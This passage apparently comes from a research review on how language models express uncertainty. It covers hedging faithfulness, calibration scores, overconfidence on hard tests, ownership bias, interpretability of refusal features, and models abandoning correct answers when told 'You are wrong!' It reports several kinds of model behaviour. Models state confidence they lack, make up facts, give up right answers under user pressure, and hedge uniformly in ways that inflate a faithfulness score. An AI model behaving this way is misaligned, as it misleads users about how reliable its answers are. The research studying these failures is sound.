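A hedge can match the model's confidence and still mislead, because the confidence may be wrong. If a popular website gives the wrong year for the bridge, a model might answer "1936" in 19 out of 20 attempts. "It almost certainly opened in 1936" would then be faithful to the model's confidence but false. Suppose the model is 95% confident in many claims like this, but only 60% of them are true. Faithful wording would present each one as almost certain. Writing "probably" each time would better convey the risk of error, but would lower the faithfulness score.

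Liu and colleagues tested whether faithfulness and calibration go together by correlating each model's faithfulness on different datasets with the calibration error of its intrinsic confidence. The correlations ranged from −0.31 for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.58 for an early version of Tulu 3 8B. A positive correlation means that the model's wording was more faithful on datasets where its confidence matched its accuracy less closely. Improving faithfulness therefore won't necessarily improve calibration, or the reverse.

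### A score that rewards hedging everything

Yona and colleagues sort a model's answers into ten bands by confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and give every band equal weight. A model that is always fully decisive then scores 0.5, which they use as a baseline. A simple average over all answers would be misleading because a model that never hedges would get a score equal to its average confidence, so a model that is usually confident would look faithful without hedging.

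They also give 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness. That is correct if the model flips a coin between full decisiveness and none, but when confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula gives other simple strategies higher scores.

| How the model words its answers | Average gap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always fully decisive | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Any level from 0 to 1, chosen at random | 0.33 | 0.67 |
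| Always half decisive | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always matches its confidence | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A model could score 0.75 by adding the same "it may be" to every answer, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 doesn't by itself show that the model hedges the answers it is less confident in. A correlation between decisiveness and confidence is better evidence, because hedging every answer equally doesn't produce one.

The baseline also assumes that a model gives answers at every level of confidence. GPT-4o mini scored 0.00 on the HaluEval dataset, although a model that never hedges is supposed to score 0.5. A score that low requires a gap close to 1 on nearly every answer. The score probably reflects how the confidence estimate works on that task more than how the model hedges.

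### Short answers without hedges

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on two sets of factual questions. One was PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things, and the other came from real search queries. When simply asked for a short answer, none of the five models hedged. Their scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. Hedging was warranted on PopQA, where even the most confident model averaged only 0.8 in confidence.

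Instructions to hedge when uncertain helped some models. On PopQA, Gemini Ultra's score rose from 0.54 to 0.70, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 0.53 to 0.63 when the prompt also included examples. On the search queries, no model scored above 0.59. Even in two of the best combinations of model and prompt, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence, so the models hedged some answers they were sure of and stated some doubtful ones without hedging. An instruction to give a less specific answer when unsure had almost no effect.

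The larger study by Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets, which covered subjects including mathematics, science and common sense as well as factual recall. They used up to 1,000 questions from each dataset, with one plain prompt and four differently worded prompts that asked the model to express uncertainty. The table shows average scores for some of the models.

| Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt for each dataset |
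|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.50 |

With the plain prompt, models often used no hedges, and their average decisiveness was close to 1 even when they were very uncertain. How the prompt worded the request for uncertainty made little difference. Larger models did slightly better than smaller ones from the same family.

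Liu and colleagues conclude that base models are less faithful than versions trained to follow instructions. With the best prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's faithfulness score rose from 0.53 before instruction training to 0.60 after it. But the correlation between its decisiveness and confidence, which measures whether it sounded less sure on datasets where it was less sure, fell from 0.65 to −0.09. For Tulu 3 8B, this correlation was 0.40 after training on example responses and −0.08 after preference training. The trained models may have scored higher because they hedged more when told to, even as their hedges became less informative. Two models are too few to settle this, and the correlations compare averages for whole datasets, not individual answers.

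In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues developed prompts to improve faithfulness. The most successful kind describes the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and adds examples of hedging language. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple request to express uncertainty and 0.75 with these prompts. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.53 to about 0.73. Human annotators preferred responses from the new prompts to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons.

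Examples of hedging language accounted for between half and four fifths of the improvement in the four models tested with the examples but no description of self-awareness. In that test, GPT-4o mini scored about 0.69 and Llama 3.1 70B about 0.68. We would expect this if the prompts work partly by making models hedge more in general. Constant hedging can also score 0.75, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from better-placed hedges. Some researchers fine-tune models for faithful hedging instead of relying on prompts.

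### Reading hedges by the model's own usage

A model might use hedges consistently but not in the way people do. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was about 90% sure, a reader who knew this could still tell how confident it was. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this kind of consistency on 11 datasets. They told the models to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. They then calculated each model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences containing each hedge, treating sentences without a hedge as a separate group.

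Within a dataset, a model's average confidence when using a hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with that hedge, with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one dataset to another, the error rose for every model, to between 12 and 29 points. For several models, the confidence behind a given hedge was higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. Such a model is more confident when it uses "perhaps" on an easy quiz than on a hard one, so a reader would need to know how hard the questions were to interpret the word.

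For most models, the order of hedges by model confidence was similar across datasets. Much of this agreement disappeared when Liu and Cohan excluded sentences without a hedge. In the table, 1 means the order was the same on every dataset and 0 means the orders were unrelated.

| Model | Agreement in order, unhedged sentences included | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
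| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Except for Qwen3-1.7B, these models were mainly consistent about whether to hedge. Readers could learn something from whether a model hedged, but little from which hedging word it used.

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors of the 13 models, but their average confidence also varied least from one hedge to another. The spread was only 8% of the mean, or about 7 points if the mean were 90%. A model with the same average confidence for every hedge would have perfectly stable hedges, but readers couldn't use them to judge how confident it was. Within model families, larger models generally had more stable hedges but not more distinct ones.

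Liu and Cohan argue that the models had a wide range of confidence to express, because their confidence generally ran from 0 to 1 within each task. However, a single very uncertain answer can widen this range. If most answers were confident, the average confidence for different hedges would be similar even if the model's hedges matched its confidence well.

A prompt of the *MetaFaith* kind made the hedges less distinct in all four models tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% of the mean to 13%, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 22% to 15%. This strengthens the suspicion that such prompts make models hedge more widely instead of placing hedges better. The result doesn't prove this, because a prompt could bring the averages closer together and still improve the match with human usage.

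### When the model is given the probability

Bad hedging can come from poor self-knowledge or from a poor choice of words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested only the choice of words by giving the model 100 estimates of a probability in each prompt, such as the risk of a flood next year. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The researchers tested nine models in six settings, from cancer to restaurant recommendations.

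The score is highest when a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers and uses all seven phrases. For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, Qwen3-32B 0.78 and Qwen3-4B 0.70, and the other six models scored lower. GPT-5.4 also gave the same answer every time it was given the same prompt. Its phrases were on average 8 percentage points away from reference values based on expert usage, while seven of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points. All nine models tended to overstate how likely events were, though GPT-5.4 did so only very slightly.

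GPT-5.4 can therefore turn a probability into a suitable phrase when given the probability. If it hedges its own answers badly, a lack of vocabulary is unlikely to be the reason. This doesn't apply to the smaller models, most of which had trouble choosing suitable phrases even when given the numbers. Giving the models a summary of the 100 estimates didn't improve their scores, so arithmetic was probably not the problem.

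No model scored above 0.40 on describing how certain the prediction was, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". The low scores partly reflect how the answers were scored. In the least certain cases, the estimates typically varied by no more than about 7 percentage points around their average, and in the most certain by less than 2. Ordinary English doesn't determine which of these is "somewhat certain" and which is "highly certain". Models also lost points for never using "completely uncertain", though it would describe none of these cases well. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the answers against the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

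### Hedging in arguments and essays

Models differ little in how often they hedge in short factual answers, because most hardly hedge there at all. They differ more in longer texts. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, asked nine models for a verdict on 200 moral dilemmas, questioned the models about their arguments, and counted several kinds of marker in the replies.

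| Marker | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The other eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verbs such as "might", per 1,000 words | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| Hedges about frequency or scope, per 1,000 words | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Replies with at least one expression of first-person doubt | 35% | 17% |

Judge models also scored how firmly each model held its position under questioning, giving 1 if the position was stable, 0.5 if the model hedged or weakened it, and 0 if the model contradicted or abandoned it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest average, at 0.53. It weakened its position in 75% of cases and contradicted or abandoned it in 9%. Llama 3.3 averaged 0.62 and Mistral Large 0.72, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus all scored 0.90 or 0.91.

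Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears slightly more tentative than the other models in the word counts and far more tentative in the judges' scores. A model can weaken its position without using a hedging word, for instance by adding that its verdict applies only if the patient agrees. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the two judges, which could have distorted the scores. But GPT-5.4, the other judge, found Claude's defences insufficient at essentially the same rate as Claude did.

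The models were responding to dilemmas with no agreed answer and were under pressure to defend themselves, so these figures don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 hedges more than other models about dates and names. Conceding may have been the right response, and Henselmans and colleagues say their scoring doesn't distinguish justified concessions from evasive ones.

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 150 essays by people with 75 by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model labelled each sentence for two kinds of hedging. "Genuine" markers, such as modal verbs and references to evidence, limit a claim or give it a basis. "Performed hesitancy" sounds uncertain without doing either. The study found no significant differences between models.

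| Markers per 100 sentences | Human experts | Human non-experts | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 28 | 18 | 24 |
| Performed hesitancy | 6 | 6 | 11 |

The models also left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 3% for experts and 8% for non-experts. Bakhshi suggests that phrases such as "remains an open question" may be a learned pattern in the models' writing.

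The sample is too small to support Bakhshi's view that the lack of differences between the four models is a sign of a pattern common to language models in general. With only 13 essays by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study could have missed even a fairly large difference. It also compared the models on combined scores, not on the rate of performed hesitancy by itself. The prompt told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which may have changed how often they hedged. No human coders formally checked the labels. The label "genuine" is also a judgement about wording. A model could write "the evidence suggests" without any evidence, and the study didn't estimate the models' confidence in any claim.

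The same model can hedge too much in essays and too little in short answers, so the seemingly contradictory findings from the two are compatible. It may guess the year a footbridge opened and state it without a hedge, then add hedges to the end of an essay because essays often end that way. A single hedging rate for the model would not show this difference.

### Hedging in other languages

The language of the conversation also affects how a model hedges. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, sorted GPT-4o's expressions of confidence into weak, moderate and strong. In Japanese, 59% were weak, while 96% in English and 91% in French were moderate or strong. Strong expressions made up 80% of the total in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English. These differences broadly follow the habits of human speakers, so they are weak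 evidence of how sure the model was. Comparing raw counts could make GPT-4o seem much less sure of its facts in Japanese than in Mandarin.

Terranova and colleagues compared hedges directly with accuracy. They tested 23 versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in seven languages, and used their human ratings to convert each hedge into a range of probabilities. Averaged over all their confidence measures, calibration was best in English, though its lead over French was not statistically significant. Calibration still differed by language after they controlled for differences in accuracy.

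The hedges were poorly calibrated overall. When the models answered without a list of options, the confidence their words conveyed differed from their accuracy by 49 percentage points on average. On multiple-choice questions, some hedges implied less than 25% confidence, although a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Even so, the hedges were better calibrated than the percentages the same models stated.

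Asking a model for a hedge may also change its confidence in its answer. The probabilities that the models gave to their choices were off by an average of 11 percentage points when they only had to choose an option, and by 28 points when the prompt also asked for a verbal expression of confidence and gave examples. A study that measures a model's confidence with one prompt and its hedges with another may therefore compare the hedges with a level of confidence the model didn't have when it wrote them.

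## Whether stated probabilities match accuracy

A percentage is easier to check than a hedge because researchers can compare it directly with accuracy. Models usually state far too much confidence on hard questions and often too little on easy ones. Their percentages can still help rank answers by reliability, even when they are badly wrong.

### Asking for a percentage and scoring it

Researchers usually ask for a probability in the prompt. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked models to reason briefly, answer, and give a probability from 0 to 1 that the answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for every option. The researchers dropped 54 responses that contained phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring such phrases.

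The most common score is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average stated confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about footbridges. Its stated confidence is 90% for 50 answers, of which 70% are right, and 60% for the other 50, of which 60% are right. The gap is 20 points in the first bin and zero in the second, so the error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

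Measured calibration depends on the choice of bins. A bin from 80% to 90% might hold equal numbers of answers with stated probabilities of 81% and 89%. If 71% of the first group and 99% of the second are right, the errors cancel and the bin looks perfectly calibrated, because the average stated probability and the accuracy are both 85%.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

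$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The footbridge answers score 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Honesty is therefore the best policy, which also makes the score usable as a training reward. The term $q(1-q)$ doesn't depend on the stated number. It is largest for toss-ups, so a model that is more often right can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated.

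ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, calculated Brier scores for 15 models on 200 private four-option questions. A random guess stated at 25% has an expected score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 despite getting only 70.5% of the questions right, compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 82.7%. The volunteer's percentages must have been more informative than Gemini's to make up for the weaker answers.

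### Good calibration without discrimination

A well-calibrated model may still lack discrimination, so *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the two separately. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence values give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

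The table applies all three scores to the same 100 footbridge answers, of which 65 are right, and changes only the percentages.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as above | 0.100 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 70% and 60% for the same two groups | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 90% for every right answer, 80% for every wrong one | 0.345 | 0.231 | 1.00 |

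Lowering the stated probability from 90% to 70% removes the calibration error but doesn't change how the answers are ranked. The model in the last row has by far the worst calibration error, yet a user who knew how its stated probabilities related to its accuracy could separate all of its right answers from its wrong ones.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro and found that calibration error was generally only weakly related to discrimination, measured by AUROC. The two were almost unrelated when a judge model inferred confidence from hedges. Discrimination was better in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in law and history, where questions depend more on recalled facts.

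In one extreme case, a model greatly overestimated how many open mathematics problems it could solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty. For the remaining 87, the model's forecasts averaged 62%, but it solved only 9 (10%). Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, whereas a forecast of 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09.

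The forecasts were still useful for choosing problems. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are too few to measure the forecasts' usefulness precisely. The selection method probably also exaggerated the overconfidence, because a model that picks the problems with its highest forecasts will tend to pick ones whose difficulty it underestimates.

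### LifeEval and the hard-easy effect

Psychologists have long known that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues looked for this hard-easy effect in 11 language models and registered their main analyses in advance. Across six question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

The researchers built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, because question sets differ in more than difficulty. Given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, a model predicts the age at death and states how likely the prediction is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any prediction. A prediction for a man who has reached 80 is fairly likely to be within 20 years of the truth, but a prediction for someone whose age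 is unknown is unlikely to be within one year.

For the one-year range, the models' average stated probability was 34%, and the actual probability was 10%. For the 20-year range, the stated probability was 81%, and the actual probability was 92%.

The table shows each model's results, with stated confidence listed first and accuracy second. The hard-easy coefficient measures how much overconfidence grows with difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means overconfidence doesn't grow, and a coefficient of about 1 means the model states much the same confidence however hard the question is. LSAT questions are logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, and SciQ questions are science trivia.

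| Model | LifeEval: stated / actual | LifeEval ECE | Hard-easy coefficient | LSAT: stated / right | SciQ: stated / right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53% / 54% | 0.040 | 0.18 | 81% / 42% | 92% / 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% / 54% | 0.063 | 0.33 | 71% / 45% | 92% / 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% / 54% | 0.031 | 0.05 | 100% / 95% | 93% / 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% / 54% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 98% / 97% | 95% / 98% |
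| o3 | 54% / 54% | 0.029 | 0.19 | 82% / 97% | 83% / 98% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80% / 53% | 0.267 | 1.00 | 67% / 29% | 84% / 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% / 53% | 0.124 | 0.78 | 64% / 35% | 87% / 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% / 54% | 0.098 | 0.19 | 97% / 97% | 93% / 97% |
| GPT-4o | 60% / 55% | 0.085 | 0.60 | 86% / 36% | 92% / 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% / 54% | 0.185 | 0.87 | 90% / 38% | 95% / 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% / 48% | 0.142 | 0.94 | 89% / 34% | 95% / 91% |

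The first five are reasoning models, and they were much better calibrated on LifeEval. Every model except Llama 3.1 8B predicted about equally well, so better predictions can't explain the difference. Some models may have memorized the life tables. A judge model found strong signs of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 0.1% of those from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was nearly as well calibrated.

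The same questions can be hard for one model and easy for another. GPT-4o got 36% of the LSAT questions right but stated 86% confidence, while the same questions were easy for o3, which was underconfident on them. Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to noise, as psychologists have done for the same effect in people. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it falls too little when questions get harder and rises too little when they get easier. Most models were also right about 97% of the time on SciQ, which left little room for overconfidence. The overall gap of 9 points therefore partly reflects the choice of questions, and an easier mix could have made the same models look underconfident.

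### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* should produce a lot of overconfidence, because its makers kept only questions that several leading models had failed. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap across bins. This measure gives large gaps more weight, so the footbridge answers would have an error of 14 points instead of 10.

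When the test came out, models had calibration errors above 80 points and got fewer than 10% of the questions right. The most accurate model on the leaderboard in autumn 2026 got 55% right, with an error of 39 points. Rising accuracy explains some of the improvement, since a model whose stated confidence is always 90% becomes better calibrated just by getting more answers right. Accuracy can't explain all the differences, because the next two models both got about 46% right but had errors of 20 and 51 points. Han, Lee and colleagues had already reported lower errors for o3 and o4-mini than for earlier OpenAI models in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (April 2025).

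The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale's figures by model as of February 2026. The GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro figures come from a 2025 version of *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Model | Right | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49 |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 72 |
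| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 83 |

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% of the questions on this test correctly and had a calibration error of 46 points, so it was almost certainly overconfident. On ConfidenceBench, it was underconfident in every category. A calibration score from one test is therefore a poor guide to another. Mistakes in this test's answer key may also inflate the calibration errors, because a model that is rightly sure of an answer then looks overconfident. The research organization FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

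### Base and instruction-tuned models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether newer models lose calibration after pretraining, as GPT-4 did in 2023, and whether the later training or the chat format causes the loss. It compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. It tested each tuned model with a plain prompt and with its chat template, which marks the text as turns between a user and an assistant.

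The table shows the expected calibration error averaged over the six models. The scores cover each model's confidence in all four options, including those it didn't choose.

| Measure of confidence | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option's letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an answer is correct | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
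| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Most of the loss of calibration appears even without the chat template, so training is the main cause. "Tuned" here covers everything the developers did after pretraining, so the comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that of training on example responses. The comparison also shows that base models are well calibrated mostly in their internal probabilities, since the percentages they stated were poorly calibrated too.

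Other studies disagree about stated confidence, with Terranova and colleagues finding that instruction tuning improved it. Tao and colleagues found that tuning improved calibration and discrimination in the Qwen3 family, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested. The scoring may explain much of the disagreement. Tao and colleagues scored only the answer a model gave, and they used a harder test. A tuned model could state a reasonable percentage for its chosen answer and still assign far too high a probability to each of the three options it would have rejected.

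### Ownership bias

To find out why the chat format makes calibration worse, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with an answer already filled in. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. When the models rated the same answer, they were more confident in it if it appeared to be their own, a tendency the researchers call ownership bias.

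| Measure of confidence | Average increase, six open models | Increase, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 16 points | 8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 22 points |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" is the average for phrases, in percentage points. Individual models varied widely, from less than 3 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46 points for the larger Qwen3 model. The bias also appeared on mathematics problems and questions without listed options, though it was usually smaller.

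As a simple remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the model's answer into the user's turn before asking how likely it is to be correct. On MMLU this lowered the calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the measure. But three of the four options in each question are wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence in all four will reduce that error. The models' ratings of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily whichever turn the answer was in. Even with the answer in the user's turn, their confidence in the four options totaled 135% to 243%, depending on the measure, when it should have been 100%.

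Ownership bias may also have affected Michael and colleagues' HaluEval task, in which the prompt presented a prewritten answer as the model's own earlier answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. About half of the answers were false. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96% on average and o3 stated 54%, so any effect of the wording differed widely between models.

### Keeping an answer when challenged

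Users often test a chatbot's confidence by asking "Are you sure?" A useful response would keep a right answer and correct a wrong one. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. Their Certainty Robustness Benchmark follows each answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate run from the same answer, "You are wrong!"

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
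|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its correct answers when asked if it was sure, but fewer than a quarter when told it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stable when asked if it was sure, but abandoned 71% of its correct answers when told it was wrong. If the models were just abandoning their least confident answers, they should have ranked similarly on both challenges. The wording seems to trigger different learned responses in different models.

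Some of the changes may not have been caused by the challenge, because models often give a different answer when they try a question again. A neutral request to answer again would have shown how many changes happen without a challenge. The marking also had only two grades, right and wrong, so a model that withdrew its answer without offering another would presumably have been marked wrong.

In a third run, Saadat and Nemzer asked each model for a confidence from 1 to 100, then added it to the model's total if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. They treat a high total as a sign of good calibration, but this rule rewards exaggeration. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model gains most, on average, by reporting 100. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest total, 13,795, and would have got 13,800 by reporting 100 every time. They take Llama 4 Scout's total of −1,785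 as a sign of overconfidence, but a model with its 36.5% accuracy would have got almost the same total by reporting 33 every time, which is slightly underconfident.

The other two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 8,543 and 7,876 points, while always saying 100 would have earned them 6,600 and 6,200. They could score that high only by stating more confidence, on average, in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Both models therefore had some usable signal of which answers were right, but they still gave up most of their right answers under one of the two challenges.

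## What happens inside a model before it answers or declines

When a model states a false date without hedging, its wording can't show whether anything inside the model marked the date as doubtful. By inspecting models' internal calculations, researchers have found such signals in many models. The signals predict fairly well whether a question can be answered or whether the model has facts about the name in the question, and changing them can make a model answer or abstain. They are much less reliable when a false answer comes from something the model has learned about a familiar subject.

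### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and every layer adds to their values. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP sublayer processes the result. After the last layer, the activations determine the probability of each possible next token.

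Researchers read activations in two main ways. They can fit a simple formula, called a probe, to labelled examples, such as the weighted sum of activations that best separates right answers from wrong ones. They can also train a second network to break the activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to a recognizable concept, such as basketball.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. In steering, they add a fixed pattern, such as the average difference between activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. They can also copy in activations from another question, or block one token from drawing on another. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026)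 reports tokens where a probe could read a model's confidence but steering did not change the confidence it stated.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for features that distinguish names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They asked two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and others almost only on unknown names, such as the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

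They then changed these features in the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every question about unknown names, and even one about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model make up facts about an invented player. These effects were weaker in the other two models, and the added pattern had to be about twice as large as the activations.

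Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, but they also controlled when the chat model declined to answer. Chat training therefore probably linked declining to a signal of unfamiliarity that the base model already had.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they approximated the model with a more interpretable one that has 30 million features. They traced which features led to a response, then tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

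Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the prompt had no chat formatting. When asked about the same unknown person in a chat, it responded with an apology that it couldn't find a record of him. The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features, which are switched on by features common to all chats. Declining therefore appears to be the default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. If the question is about Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

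Interventions mostly supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes responded with words such as "Underspecified".

The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and substantially weakening them made the model decline. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name a paper. A question about when the Mill Lane footbridge opened could lead to the same kind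 of error, because Mill Lane is a common street name and the model might treat it as familiar without knowing the date.

The account is incomplete. Strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successful cases. These examples show that the mechanism exists, but not what share of the model's false answers it explains.

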